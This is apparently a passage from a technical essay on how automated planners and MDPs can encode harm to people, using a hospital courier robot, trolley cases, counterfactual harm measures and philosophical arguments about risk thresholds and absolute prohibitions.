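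A violated `always` condition adds its penalty once, whether the violation lasts one step or the whole plan. Gerevini and Long list the length of a violation among the things a later version of the language might measure. A condition that is false from the start cannot affect which plan is chosen. Percassi and Gerevini, who extend the method to other kinds of preference, remove it before planning and add its penalty to every plan. Suppose patient 1 is already injured when the robot sets out. If one condition covers both patients, it is removed and the robot takes both short corridors. If each patient has a separate condition, patient 1 loses protection but patient 2 is still protected at *W* = 8.

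### Moving the penalty onto the harmful act

With `forgo` at the end, short-short has a running cost of 4 until the robot has finished moving. A search that prefers partial plans with low costs so far does little to avoid the collisions, unless its estimate of the remaining cost includes the penalty. Wright, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Compiling Away Soft Trajectory Constraints in Planning*, therefore try adding the penalty when an action breaks the condition and refunding it when a later action restores the condition. Every plan's total cost stays the same, but refunds are negative action costs, which few planners support.

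Wright and colleagues also test versions with no negative costs. In one of them, breaking a condition costs 2*W* and every further step in violation costs *W*. For the courier with a single `always` condition against injuries and *W* = 8, short-short costs 4 + 16 + 8 = 28 instead of 12, and the planner switches to long-long. Short-long costs 35 and long-short costs 27, although each injures one person, because an earlier injury leaves more steps in violation. They acknowledge that the version with only positive costs can change which plan is optimal.

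An `always` condition needs none of this, because a plan that has broken it cannot repair it, so the penalty never has to be reversed. The designer can split the short corridor into two actions. One requires `harm-done` to be false and costs 2 + *W*, and the other requires it to be true and costs 2. Every plan has the same total cost as with `forgo`, and the running cost includes the penalty as soon as the harm occurs.

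The second action must cost only 2 if the penalty is to apply once per fact. Percassi and Gerevini describe an optimisation for actions that always violate a preference, which moves the penalty from `forgo` onto the action. Their brief description includes no check for whether the plan has already violated the preference. Without one, short-short would cost 4 + 16 = 20, because the penalty would apply to each act. Patients would be safer, but the planner would be solving a different problem from the one the designer wrote.

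### Ethical rules as soft goals

*Generating preferred plans with ethical features*, by Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru, applies soft goals directly to moral theory. A designer writes ethical rules that state preferences among ethical features, and the paper presents these rules as a way to represent several ethical theories and combine their strengths. Jedwabny (2022) later introduced PDDL-Ethical, an extension of PDDL, in *A preference-based approach to machine ethics for automated planning*.

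Zhong and colleagues use that extension in their interactive system, where a language model writes the user's rules in PDDL-Ethical and Jedwabny's method turns them into action costs. A feature can be positive or negative, and their example of a negative one is dishonesty. The user rates how much dishonesty matters from 1 to 5, but this rating does not determine whether a robot that has lied once incurs a further cost for lying again, or whether lying to two people is worse than lying to one.

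Whether repeated harms are counted also affects how to turn a ranking of harms into penalties. Suppose a fracture should outrank any number of bruises and there are ten patients. If each patient has one fact for a bruise, with a penalty of 1, bruises can add at most 10, so a penalty of 11 for a fracture is enough. If every bruising collision adds 1, the designer needs a limit on the number of collisions in a plan before any penalty for a fracture is certain to be high enough. Facts make rankings easier to set up, but they ignore repetition.

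The system relies on the user to check the generated code, and a model tested on an earlier version of the method succeeded in generating code 82.2% of the time. Zhong and colleagues assume that users know some PDDL but recognise that the intended users often will not. Someone who doesn't know PDDL could easily miss a misplaced `forall`, because it is valid code. The system's comparison of plans with and without the rules would reveal the mistake only on a problem in which the robot can hurt more than one person.

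### What the planner has to remember

The plan is the same whether a designer writes a reward or a penalty, and whether they encode permanent harm with `forgo` or a split action. Penalties on facts and costs on actions can lead to different plans when harm repeats or heals. A penalty for each patient still injured at the end gives the robot a reason to treat them, while a cost for each collision does not. A hospital can use both, with a cost of 8 for each collision and a penalty of 5 for each injury that remains at the end. The robot then takes the long corridors and treats anyone already hurt if the treatment costs less than 5.

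To count repeated harm only once, the planner needs a fact in the state that distinguishes a first injury from a second. A fixed cost on the short corridor can't do this because it would be the same both times. Counting every injury with a cost per act doesn't require such a fact. Leaving aside the bookkeeping facts, the courier has three reachable states with a cost per act, five with one shared harm fact and seven with a fact for each patient. With 20 patients, using a fact for each can multiply the number of states by about a million.

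## Harm the agent does, allows or uses as a means

Every injury in the courier example so far has come from a collision with the robot. Suppose that a loose shelf in the pharmacy is also about to fall on a third patient. If the robot's first action is to hold the shelf until this patient has moved away, at a cost of 4, nobody there gets hurt. If the robot does anything else first, the shelf falls. The fall is an outside event, meaning a change that the agent does not cause. (Planning researchers call it an exogenous event.)

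Adding a cost *w* to the robot's own harmful acts does not make it help. Long-long costs 18, and holding the shelf first raises the total to 22. Ignoring the shelf is not an action, so the plan never incurs *w* for it, however high *w* is. If the goal requires that nobody is injured at the end, a plan that lets the shelf fall is not acceptable, so the robot holds the shelf despite the extra cost of 4.

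The table gives the optimal plan under five encodings, with prices and penalties of 8 and no `treat` action.

| Encoding | Optimal plan | Ordinary cost | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per harmful act | long, long | 18 | injured |
| Goal: nobody injured at the end | hold, long, long | 22 | safe |
| Penalty for each injured patient | hold, long, long | 22 | safe |
| Ban on a permanent harm fact that only collisions set | long, long | 18 | injured |
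| Ban on a permanent harm fact that collisions and the shelf set | hold, long, long | 22 | safe |

The last two rows differ only in whether the designer lists `was-injured` among the effects of the falling shelf, which determines whether the robot is held responsible for an accident it could have prevented.

An end condition that everyone be unhurt can also rule out every plan. If the shelf is out of the robot's reach, no plan meets the condition, so the robot never delivers the medicine. A penalty for each injured patient avoids this, because the unavoidable injury adds 8 to every plan's total and doesn't change how the plans rank.

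The `dont-disturb` constraint becomes ambiguous here. Its formula compares states, and patient 3 is unhurt at the start, so the formula would require the robot to hold the shelf. But the planner that enforces the constraint checks only the effects of the agent's own actions, so it would let the shelf fall. The formula and the check agree under Weld and Etzioni's assumption that the agent causes all change.

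### Vigilance

Asimov's law also forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni call an agent vigilant if it prevents a human from harming herself, and they note that a computer already does this in a primitive way when it asks whether the user really wants to delete every file. They suggest adding an argument to `dont-disturb` and `restore` that names whose behaviour the constraint covers. With `self`, the constraint covers only the agent's own actions. With `Sam`, the agent also cleans up after Sam and tries to stop him from breaking the constraint. With `everyone`, it tries to prevent all violations.

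They then give three objections to their own suggestion. The agent does not know what other people are trying to do, so it might undo something they want, or tidy up while they are still working. Users would probably find a vigilant agent extremely annoying. An agent with incomplete information might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent.

The first two objections are weak in the shelf example because nobody wants the shelf to fall. They would apply if patient 3 were climbing the shelf to fetch something. The objection about endless looking doesn't apply either, as long as the model lists the event and its time. It would apply to a robot that had to find loose shelves itself, because checking the hospital's many rooms would delay the medicine. These objections therefore count against a general duty to watch over people, but they leave open whether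 a robot should prevent a known injury at a known cost.

### Values on actions, facts and events

Lindner and colleagues assign moral values to facts and actions in a framework that can express the difference between causing harm and allowing it. Each value, written *u*, can be any real number, and a fact or action is bad if its value is negative. The value of a final state is the sum of the values of its facts.

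An outside event has preconditions and effects like an action, but the agent does not choose it. It happens at each of its listed time points if its preconditions are true. At every step the agent acts first, and then the events due at that step take effect. If a plan ends before the last scheduled event, the model adds empty actions, which do nothing, until that event's time has passed. An agent therefore cannot avoid the consequences of a plan by stopping early.

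In their model of the lever case, the bystander has to pull the lever at time 0 to divert the tram. At time 1 the tram moves onto whichever track the lever selects, and at time 2 it hits whoever is there. The five people have a value of 5 if they survive and −5 if they die, and the one person on the side track has a value of 1 or −1. In the footbridge case, a single event at time 1 kills the five unless the large man is already on the track. The values are the same as in the lever case. In both cases, acting leads to a final state worth 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing leads to one worth 1 − 5 = −4.

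### Six principles

Lindner and colleagues define when a plan is permissible under each of six principles. The deontological principle forbids actions with a negative value, so it permits pulling the lever (0) but not pushing the man (−1). Under the utilitarian principle, the final state must be worth at least as much as every other state the agent could reach.

Under the Asimovian principle, a plan is permissible only if, for each bad fact that is true at its end, no alternative sequence of actions would have made that fact false at the end. The alternative does not have to reach the goal. In the lever case, pulling is impermissible because doing nothing would have saved the one person, and doing nothing is impermissible because pulling would have saved the five. The test applies to each harm separately, so both options are impermissible even though nobody could have saved all six.

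The do-no-harm principle allows fewer alternatives. It considers only what would have happened if the agent had left out some of the actions in its plan. Let *X* be any set of actions in the plan π, and let *s*ₙ⁻ˣ be the final state when the agent replaces those actions with empty ones. The plan is permissible if, for every fact *f*:

$$\text{if } s_n \models f \ \text{and} \ u(f) < 0, \ \text{then } s_n^{-X} \models f \ \text{for every } X$$

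Under the do-no-harm principle, a plan may end with a harm only if the harm would still be there no matter which of the plan's actions the agent left out. Doing nothing is therefore always permissible. Do-no-harm also permits every plan that the Asimovian principle permits, because leaving out actions is one way to produce an alternative plan.

The do-no-instrumental-harm principle forbids harm only when it is a means to the goal. A fact is a means if deleting it from the effects of one or more of the plan's actions would stop the plan from reaching its goal. The principle of double effect requires a plan to pass both the deontological and do-no-instrumental-harm tests. It also requires that at least one goal fact be good, that no goal fact be bad, and that the final state have a value above 0.

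The table shows which choices are permissible.

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | yes | no | yes |
| Utilitarian | yes | yes | no |
| Do-no-harm | no | no | yes |
| Asimovian | no | no | no |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | yes | no | yes |
| Double effect | yes | no | no |

Unlike the deontological principle, the do-no-instrumental-harm principle separates the two cases without using the values of the actions. If the death on the side track is deleted from the lever model, the tram still misses the five people. If `man=deadOnTrack` is deleted from the effects of pushing, the man stays on the bridge and the tram kills the five.

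But this result depends on how the modeller divides the world into facts. In the footbridge model, one fact records both that the man is on the track and that he is dead. Suppose the modeller uses separate facts for his position and his death, and lets his position alone stop the tram. Deleting only his death leaves him on the track, so the tram still stops and the five survive. His death is therefore no longer a means, and the principle permits the push.

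### Leaving out parts of a plan

To apply the do-no-harm test, a program replays the plan without some of its actions. Removing an action often makes a later one impossible, and the replay then skips that one too. For the courier's long-short plan, leaving out the short corridor keeps patient 2 safe, so the plan is impermissible. Leaving out only the long corridor also keeps patient 2 safe, because the robot never gets to the lobby. The test therefore shows that the plan caused the injury but not which action was at fault.

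The test has to consider leaving out different sets of actions, because comparing the whole plan with doing nothing can miss the harm. Suppose patient 1 is already injured, and the robot treats the patient and then injures them again by knocking them over. The patient ends up injured whether the robot carries out the whole plan or does nothing. They end up uninjured only if the robot treats them and leaves out the collision.

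Lindner and colleagues give two examples of why the test for means also has to consider sets of deletions. In the first, an agent switches on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object visible. Deleting the light from only one action changes nothing, because the other still illuminates the object, so the test has to delete both. In the second, an agent presses a toggle switch twice. Deleting both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, so the test has to delete only one to show that pressing the switch matters.

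A harm can be a means to the goal even if the plan did not cause it. In an artificial example, an action makes a harmful fact true, and an outside event would make it true anyway. The event also makes the goal true, but only if the harmful fact matches another fact that the action controls. If the harm is deleted from the action's effects, the two facts no longer match and the goal fails, so the harm counts as a means. If the action is skipped, the harm and the goal both still come about, so the do-no-harm principle permits the plan.

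### Why a fact or an action cost is not enough

The fact `(injured patient3)` is the same whether the shelf fell on the patient or the robot knocked the patient over. It records what happened but not what would have happened otherwise. An action cost is similarly limited because it is the same wherever the agent uses the action. A cost of 8 for pulling the lever applies whether or not anyone is on the side track, and a designer cannot assign a cost to leaving the lever alone because no action represents it.

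A designer can record some of the harm the agent causes with a fact such as `injured-by-robot`, which only the robot's actions make true. This works for collisions because the injury is a direct effect of taking the corridor. Pulling the lever, however, has no direct harmful effect, and the tram causes the death two steps later. To record who caused the death, the designer would have to trace every chain of events from the agent's actions to a harm and write the result into the tram's effects.

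Krarup and colleagues express the do-no-harm rule as a condition on each fact *p* in the final state:

$$Bad(p) \rightarrow \neg Caused(p)$$

A designer can label a fact `Bad`, but a program has to compute `Caused`, because it depends on the whole plan and on what would have happened without parts of it.

It is just as hard to tell from the final state or the total cost whether a harm was a means or a side effect. Suppose the robot takes the short corridor to the ward, and patient 2 is injured. In one version the ward door is locked, and the robot gets in only because a nurse runs out to help patient 2. In the other version the door is unlocked. The final state has the robot in the ward and patient 2 injured in both versions, and the corridor costs 2 in both, but the injury is a means only when the door is locked.

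In the original courier problem both injuries are side effects, so the do-no-instrumental-harm principle permits short-short. The principle of double effect may permit it too. If the delivery is worth 3, each injury −1 and everything else 0, short-short has a total value of 3 − 2 = 1, which is positive. Long-long would have a total value of 3 and hurt nobody, but the double-effect conditions do not compare a plan with less harmful ones. A robot that follows either principle and otherwise minimises cost would injure both patients to reduce the plan's cost by 14, so the designer would still need a ban, a price or a penalty to protect them.

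### The cost of checking a plan

A program can check whether a plan ends with an injury, or add up the plan's costs, in one pass through the plan. The deontological principle is equally easy to check. For the other principles, the program must also consider what the agent did not do, and Lindner and colleagues prove how hard this is in the worst case.

| Principle | Difficulty of checking a given plan |
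|---|---|
| Deontological | polynomial time |
| Do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm, double effect | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian, Asimovian | PSPACE-complete |

For the co-NP-complete principles, a single set of deleted actions can prove that a plan is impermissible, and a program can check this quickly by replaying the plan without those actions. To prove that the plan is permissible, the program may have to try every set, and a plan with *n* actions has 2ⁿ of them.

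The utilitarian and Asimovian principles are harder to check because the alternatives include plans unrelated to the one being checked. For the Asimovian principle, a program can use a planner to test, for each harm in the final state, whether any sequence of actions avoids it. Checking one plan can therefore be as hard as planning.

### Generating do-no-harm plans

In *Moral Planning*, a student project at the University of Freiburg, Benninger (2018) built a planner that searches for plans the do-no-harm principle permits. It uses A\*, a standard search method that always extends the partial plan with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. Benninger adds a penalty to that sum for each harmful fact the partial plan has caused. The search keeps harmful partial plans because a later action may undo the harm. Any plan that reaches the goal must pass the full do-no-harm test,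 so the plan returned is always permissible, but it may not be the lowest-cost permissible plan.

The test problems come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. Benninger added cats, which die if the player or a crate moves onto their square, and trains, which crash if a crate is on the track when they pass. The table gives the plan cost and search time for three versions of the method, with a one-hour time limit.

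| Problem | Cost, ordinary A\* | Cost, permissible plan | Test every state | Count harmful facts, test finished plans | Only test finished plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.015 s | 0.011 s | 0.010 s |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 0.679 s | 0.039 s | 0.040 s |
| 3 | 5 | 22 | 0.254 s | 0.213 s | 0.629 s |
| 4 | 5 | 22 | over 1 hour | 775 s | 809 s |

Ordinary A\* took less than 0.01 seconds on each problem, but its plans crashed the train in problem 1 and killed the cat in the other three. Problem 4 is problem 3 with an unavoidable train crash added. The permissible plans for these two problems have the same cost, but finding one took more than a thousand times as long in problem 4. In problem 3 the final state contains no harm, so the planner has no harm to test. In problem 4 it has to establish that its plan did not cause the crash, and a plan with 22 actions has 4,194,304 sets of actions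 that could be deleted.

The quickest method on problems 3 and 4 guides the search with a penalty for every harmful fact, regardless of who caused it, and applies the causal test only when a plan reaches the goal. In problem 4 the crash adds the same penalty to almost every state, so it hardly affects the search. With this guidance the planner examined 2,112 states, compared with 10,656 when it only tested finished plans. Four small puzzles are too few to show that this works in general, but a designer could try the same combination with an existing planner.

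The experiments also showed that the test may miss a shortened plan that avoids the harm. Planners usually turn "move right" into many separate actions, such as "move right from square A to square B". If the test leaves out an early move, the later ones no longer fit the player's position, so the replay skips them. Benninger rewrote the actions so that the player could move right from any square. For one small puzzle, this increased the time needed to prepare the problem from 0.07 to 32.9 seconds.

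In that puzzle, a crate stands on the track from the start, and the player walks past it to push a different crate onto its target. With the rewritten actions, if one step is left out, the remaining moves happen to push the first crate off the track. The planner therefore rejects the plan, although the train would also have crashed if the player had done nothing. Whether the plan counts as causing the crash depends on how the modeller wrote the movement actions.

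### Harm that would have happened anyway

The do-no-harm test can also miss harm the robot plainly does. Suppose the loose shelf is now above patient 1 in the first short corridor, out of the robot's reach, and will fall after the robot has passed. If the robot knocks the patient over first, staff carry the patient away and the shelf hits nobody.

Patient 1 ends up injured even if the robot leaves out the collision, so the do-no-harm principle permits the robot to run into the patient. The Asimovian principle also permits it, because no other plan avoids the injury. A planner that minimises cost among permissible plans will choose short-long, which costs 11, over long-long, which costs 18. A penalty for each injured patient gives the same result, since it adds the same amount to both plans. Adding a cost of 8 to the collision raises short-long to 19, so the robot takes the long corridors.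 Here the simplest encoding protects the patient from a collision that the causal test permits.

Philosophers call it preemption when one cause acts before another can. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball that would have killed him anyway hits his body. If an event harms someone only when they would have been better off without it, the heart attack did Batman no harm.

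Their solution uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that determine each variable from others. To test whether an event caused an outcome, they change the event but may hold some other variables at their actual values. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If that fact is held fixed and the heart attack is removed, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Likewise, the shelf hit nobody. If that fact is held fixed and the collision is removed, patient 1 is well, so the robot caused the injury.

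Beckers and colleagues then say that an event harms a person if the outcome is worse for the person than a default level of well-being, and the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one. The default separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Batman decides not to give Robin golf clubs, Robin is worse off than he might have been. But Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, so the default is having none and Batman has not harmed him. If Batman had bought Robin clubs every season, the default could be to receive them, and withholding them would then harm him.

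This definition can count a failure to act as a cause, so it can also cover the original example of the falling shelf. The robot harms patient 3 by not holding the shelf if the default is that the patient is unhurt, but not if the default is whatever would happen without the robot. Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm principle never counts this failure to act as harm, because its baseline is doing nothing.

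The verdict also depends on which alternatives the modeller includes. In another example from the same paper, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid hitting a stationary car, and the driver, Bob, suffers a minor injury. Doing nothing would have injured him more severely. If that was the car's only other option, the paper calls the injury harm but not strict harm, which lets the manufacturer argue that it was justified. Bob says that he could have avoided both the stationary car and the fence if his car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes alerting him as an option, the car strictly harmed him.

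### How much harm, and compared with what

Deciding whether an agent caused harm produces a yes or no, which a planner can use as a fact that the goal forbids or as a fact with a penalty. A designer who wants a price that reflects severity needs an amount. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extend their definition to provide one. If the actual outcome has utility *u*(*o*), an alternative action would have caused an outcome with utility *u*(*o*′), and the default is *d*, the harm is

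$$\max\big(0,\ \min(d, u(o')) - u(o)\big)$$

If there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest of these values. The formula excludes any loss below the default that the agent could not have prevented. Their example is a restaurant bill of $100 where the customary tip is $20, but the customer has only $5 to tip. If she leaves $1, she harms the waiter by the $4 she could have added, not the full $19 shortfall.

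In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare the agent's action with a default action instead of a default level of well-being. For each possible outcome, they calculate how much better off the person would have been under the default action, counting this as 0 if the person would have been worse off. They then average these amounts, weighted by probability.

The main example from Richens and colleagues compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Survival is the same, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. If the default action is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without it.

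Beckers and colleagues calculate that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. In their view, treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, including those the disease would have killed later, because this is another case of preemption. Treatment 1 harms the patients who die under it but would have survived under treatment 2, which is 20% × 80% = 16% if the treatments' effects are independent. They object to using no treatment as the default because a doctor who treats nobody would then harm nobody, and so would do better on harm than one who gives treatment 2.

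Beckers and colleagues' own method depends just as much on the default. In one example, five patients will die unless a hospital kidnaps a healthy passer-by called Billy and takes his organs. They set the default at everyone's current state of health and conclude that taking the organs harms Billy, while leaving him alone harms nobody. But the five patients are currently alive, so if being alive is their default, leaving Billy alone harms all five. The conclusion holds only if the patients' default includes dying of their illness.

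The methods also differ in how easy they are to compute. Deciding whether an event caused harm under Beckers and colleagues' definition is intractable in the worst case, though they expect the models to be small in practice. Richens and colleagues reply that the definition cannot handle cases like their study of the drug aripiprazole, where dose and response both vary continuously. Using their own measure in that study, they found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

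To use their measure in decisions, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from an action's ordinary utility, with λ chosen by the designer. The ordinary utility already includes what happens to people, so this penalty comes on top of any injury already counted there. Suppose the courier's total counts 8 for every injury, whoever causes it, and the default action is to stay in the pharmacy and do nothing. With λ = 1, an injury the robot causes counts 16 and one it only fails to prevent counts 8. The robot holds the shelf, because long-long without holding it comes to 18 + 8 = 26 and holding it comes to 22. It will injure one patient to protect others only if it protects more than two.

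In the two tram cases, acting kills one person and saves five. The agent acts if λ is below 4 and refuses if it is above 4. The result is the same in the lever and bridge cases because the measure separates harm caused from harm allowed but does not depend on whether the harm was a means.

Richens and colleagues also prove a more general limit on what they call factual objectives, which depend only on the situation, the action and the outcome. Objectives that penalise acts or facts about the outcome are factual. Under mild conditions, for any factual objective there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes that makes the objective favour a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent learns the new outcomes perfectly. An action is needlessly harmful if an alternative does less expected harm and is at least as good overall.

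In one investment example, an assistant manages $80 that Alice has put into the stock market. It can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant that penalises variation in her return never makes the trade, because the trade leaves the variation unchanged. Instead, it reduces or cancels the investment, treating market losses as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises only the harm it causes never reduces her expected return.

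The theorem means that a designer can convert counterfactual harm into a fixed action cost for one model, but may have to recalculate it when the model changes. For example, if the shelf is above patient 1, Richens and colleagues' basic measure gives the courier's collision with the patient a harm of 0, because the patient would have been injured anyway. If someone repairs the shelf, the collision has a harm of 1, although the corridor, the patient and the robot's action are the same. For cases like this, Richens and colleagues offer a version of the measure that follows particular causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues object that it lets the modeller choose which paths count.

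## Harm that is only probable

In the examples so far, a robot that enters an occupied short corridor always injures the patient there. In a real hospital, the patient might step aside in time. Suppose that a robot entering a short corridor injures the patient there with probability *p*, independently of what happens in the other, and that the long corridors are still safe. A plan then no longer determines the final state, since short-short may injure neither patient, one or both.

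### Policies and expected cost

Researchers usually model such problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). In an MDP, an action can have several possible results, and a transition function *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. The agent follows a policy rather than a fixed sequence of actions. A policy assigns an action to every state, so the agent can react to what has happened. For example, a courier following a policy might take the short corridor first, then the long one if patient 1 is injured and the short one if not.

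Costs can depend on the result of an action as well as on the action itself, so the designer can charge *w* only when a collision injures someone. The lowest expected cost from state *s*, written *V*(*s*), satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} T(s, a, s')\,\big[c(s, a, s') + V(s')\big]$$

with *V* = 0 in the ward. On either leg, the long corridor costs 9 and the short one costs 2 + *pw* on average, so the robot takes the short corridor when

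$$p \cdot w < 7$$

When injury is certain (*p* = 1), this reduces to the earlier rule that *w* must be below 7. Setting *w* = 8 protected both patients when injury was certain, but the robot now accepts any risk up to 0.875. At *w* = 1000, it accepts any risk up to 0.007, or about one injury in 143 trips.

If the designer instead leaves the 8 as a fixed penalty on the short corridor, the robot avoids the corridor even when the risk is one in a million, because the penalty applies whether or not anyone is injured. A designer who moves from certain harm to risk therefore has to decide whether *w* is the penalty for an injury or for an act that might cause one.

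*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that gives the moral objective the smallest weight that still guarantees an ethically optimal policy. For the courier with *p* = 0.03, this weight would be just above 233. If the risk falls to 0.003, the weight has to rise above 2,333, so a weight calculated for one set of probabilities may be too low for another.

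A weight on harm large enough to stand in for a lexicographic ranking has the opposite fault. At *w* = 10¹³, the robot takes the long corridor to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists implausible weight on small probabilities of astronomically bad outcomes as a possible fault of maximising expected utility.

Encoding harm as a cost also does not limit the total harm. At *w* = 1000 and *p* = 0.006, the robot takes both short corridors on every errand. Over 1,000 errands, it injures about 12 people and saves 14,000 units of ordinary cost, which is more than the 12,000 units that the injuries add.

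With a separate penalty for each injury, the robot has no reason to change its plan after a collision, because the next injury will add the same penalty. With a single penalty *W* on one shared fact, `harm-done`, the best plan can depend on whether patient 1 is injured. Let *W* = 20 and *p* = 0.4. The optimal policy takes the short corridor first. If patient 1 escapes injury, the robot takes the long corridor past patient 2, because the short one would add an expected penalty of 8 and save only 7. If patient 1 is injured, the penalty has already been incurred, so the robot takes the short corridor and puts patient 2 at risk too. This policy has an expected cost of 16.2, against 18 for taking the long corridor both times.

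### Forbidding any risk

An obvious way to extend a strict ban on harm to risk is to rule out every policy that might injure someone. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* includes a theory of this form, under which it is wrong to take any chance of breaking the law. The planner combines the possible results of an action with a logical "or", so a single bad result, however unlikely, makes the action wrong.

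If the long corridors carry no risk of injury, the courier robot takes them. But if each one carries a one-in-a-million risk, every policy that reaches the ward violates the prohibition, and the robot has no acceptable plan.

If the ban on possible injury becomes the top level of a ranking, the planner can produce a plan again, but the plan may be terrible. All the policies break the rule, so they tie at the top level and ordinary cost decides between them. The robot takes both short corridors, even if it has a 90% chance of injuring the patient in each. The designer can avoid this by ranking policies by the expected number of injuries instead of by whether an injury is possible. The robot then takes the long corridors, but it would also accept a delay of any length to reduce the risk of injury by one in a billion.

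### A limit on the probability of harm

A chance constraint allows some risk but not too much. It requires that

$$P(\text{someone is injured}) \le \delta$$

where the designer chooses δ. With a limit of 0.05 and *p* = 0.03, a plan with one short corridor has a risk of 0.03 and is acceptable. Short-short has a risk of 1 − 0.97² = 0.0591 and is not. The best fixed plan therefore uses one short corridor, at an ordinary cost of 11. As with certain harm, no fixed price singles out this compromise.

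Many robots replan as they go. Suppose the planner returns short-long, and the robot passes patient 1 safely, then plans again from the lobby with a fresh limit of 0.05. The remaining short corridor has a risk of only 0.03, so the new plan uses it. Each plan met the limit, but the journey as a whole had a risk of 0.0591. If the first plan had been long-short, which has the same cost, the robot would have used only one short corridor.

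The designer can prevent this by deducting the risk already taken from the limit. After the first short corridor, 0.02 remains, which is too little for the second. The state then has to include the risk taken so far, since a robot that reached the lobby by the long corridor may still take a short one. Some people will find this odd, because the danger to patient 1 has passed and patient 2 faces the same danger whichever corridor the robot took first. If harm is encoded as a cost instead, each leg adds its own expected cost and no deduction is needed, so replanning in the lobby gives the same answer as planning in the pharmacy.

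A chance constraint on "someone is injured" has the same weakness as the shared fact, because once the robot has injured patient 1, a second injury cannot make the event more certain. A policy that takes the short corridor first, and takes it again only if patient 1 is injured, has a risk of exactly 0.03 and an expected ordinary cost of 10.79, slightly below the fixed plan's 11.

The limit's effect depends heavily on how much activity it covers. In the table, plans are fixed, the limit is 0.05 and every errand involves different patients.

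| The limit covers | Short corridors the robot may use | Risk that someone is injured over 100 errands |
|---|---|---|
| Each corridor | two on every errand | 0.998 |
| Each errand | one on every errand | 0.952 |
| The robot's whole working life | one, once | 0.03 |

A limit on each act still lets the probability of harm build up over many acts until harm is almost certain. A limit on each plan has the same problem, though the probability builds more slowly, and someone can evade it by splitting a delivery into two errands, one to the lobby and one to the ward. A lifetime limit caps the total, but the robot may use it up on a routine delivery and have nothing left for an urgent one. If the hospital instead divides a lifetime limit of 0.05 equally among 1,000 errands, each gets 0.00005, which is too little for the robot ever to use a short corridor.

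### The argument against absolute prohibitions

Philosophers have found the same difficulty in moral theories that forbid certain acts whatever the benefits. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) describes a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people, who can be saved only by shooting the skier. One such theory forbids intentionally killing an innocent person, but nobody is certain whether the skier means to cause the avalanche.

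Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out the general argument, which runs as follows:

1. An absolute prohibition forbids acts of some kind, such as killing the innocent, however much good they would do.
2. Agents often do not know whether an act is of that kind, so the theory needs a rule for acts that have a probability *p* of being so.
3. If the rule forbids every act with *p* above zero, it forbids almost everything.
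4. If the rule forbids only acts with *p* equal to 1, it forbids almost nothing.
5. If the rule forbids acts with *p* above some threshold, two acts can each fall below the threshold while the chance that at least one of them is of the forbidden kind lies above it.
6. If an agent may perform each of two acts whether or not it performs the other, it may perform both.

The threshold rule conflicts with the last premise. If the threshold is 0.05 and two skiers on different slopes each have a 0.03 chance of being innocent, the theory allows the agent to shoot either one to save the people below. But it forbids shooting both, because that carries a 0.0591 chance of killing an innocent person.

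Huemer illustrates the premise about zero risk with the duty to keep promises. Any act has some tiny chance of breaking a promise the agent has forgotten, so an absolute duty with no tolerance for risk would forbid every act. For punishment, he uses the example of a criminal court, which can never convict anyone if it must be certain of guilt. If it accepts less, it will almost certainly punish some innocent people over time, and those who set it up know this.

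He extends the argument to any theory that ranks one consideration above all amounts of another, which would include ranking injuries above time. In one case, a donor with $20,000 thinks that an artistic masterpiece matters more than any amount of poverty relief. Two artists need $10,000 each, and each one's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold at which the donor would fund art over poverty relief. If the donor treats the money as one gift, the chance of at least one masterpiece is above the threshold, so the donor should fund both artists. If the donor treats it as two gifts, each falls short and all the money should go to the poor.

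### Replies to the argument

One reply is to prohibit only intentional harm. An agent that does not know what its actions will cause may still know what it intends, so it could follow a rule that tolerates no risk and still act. Huemer reports Jackson and Smith's objection that people cannot be certain of their own intentions, since some may be unconscious. He suggests that the rule could cover only conscious intentions, but he thinks a more serious difficulty is that an agent may intend to harm someone without being sure whether that person is innocent, as in the skier case. The rule must then still specify which probabilities matter.

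The objection about unconscious intentions is weaker for a planner, because a program can test whether a harm was a means to the goal. But this version of the rule would not protect the hospital's patients, because the courier's collisions are side effects.

Another reply, *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008), keeps the threshold but bases the prohibition on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to their own 0.03 chance of being shot while innocent, but not to the other skier's risk. Neither risk passes the threshold, so the agent may shoot both and the conflict disappears.

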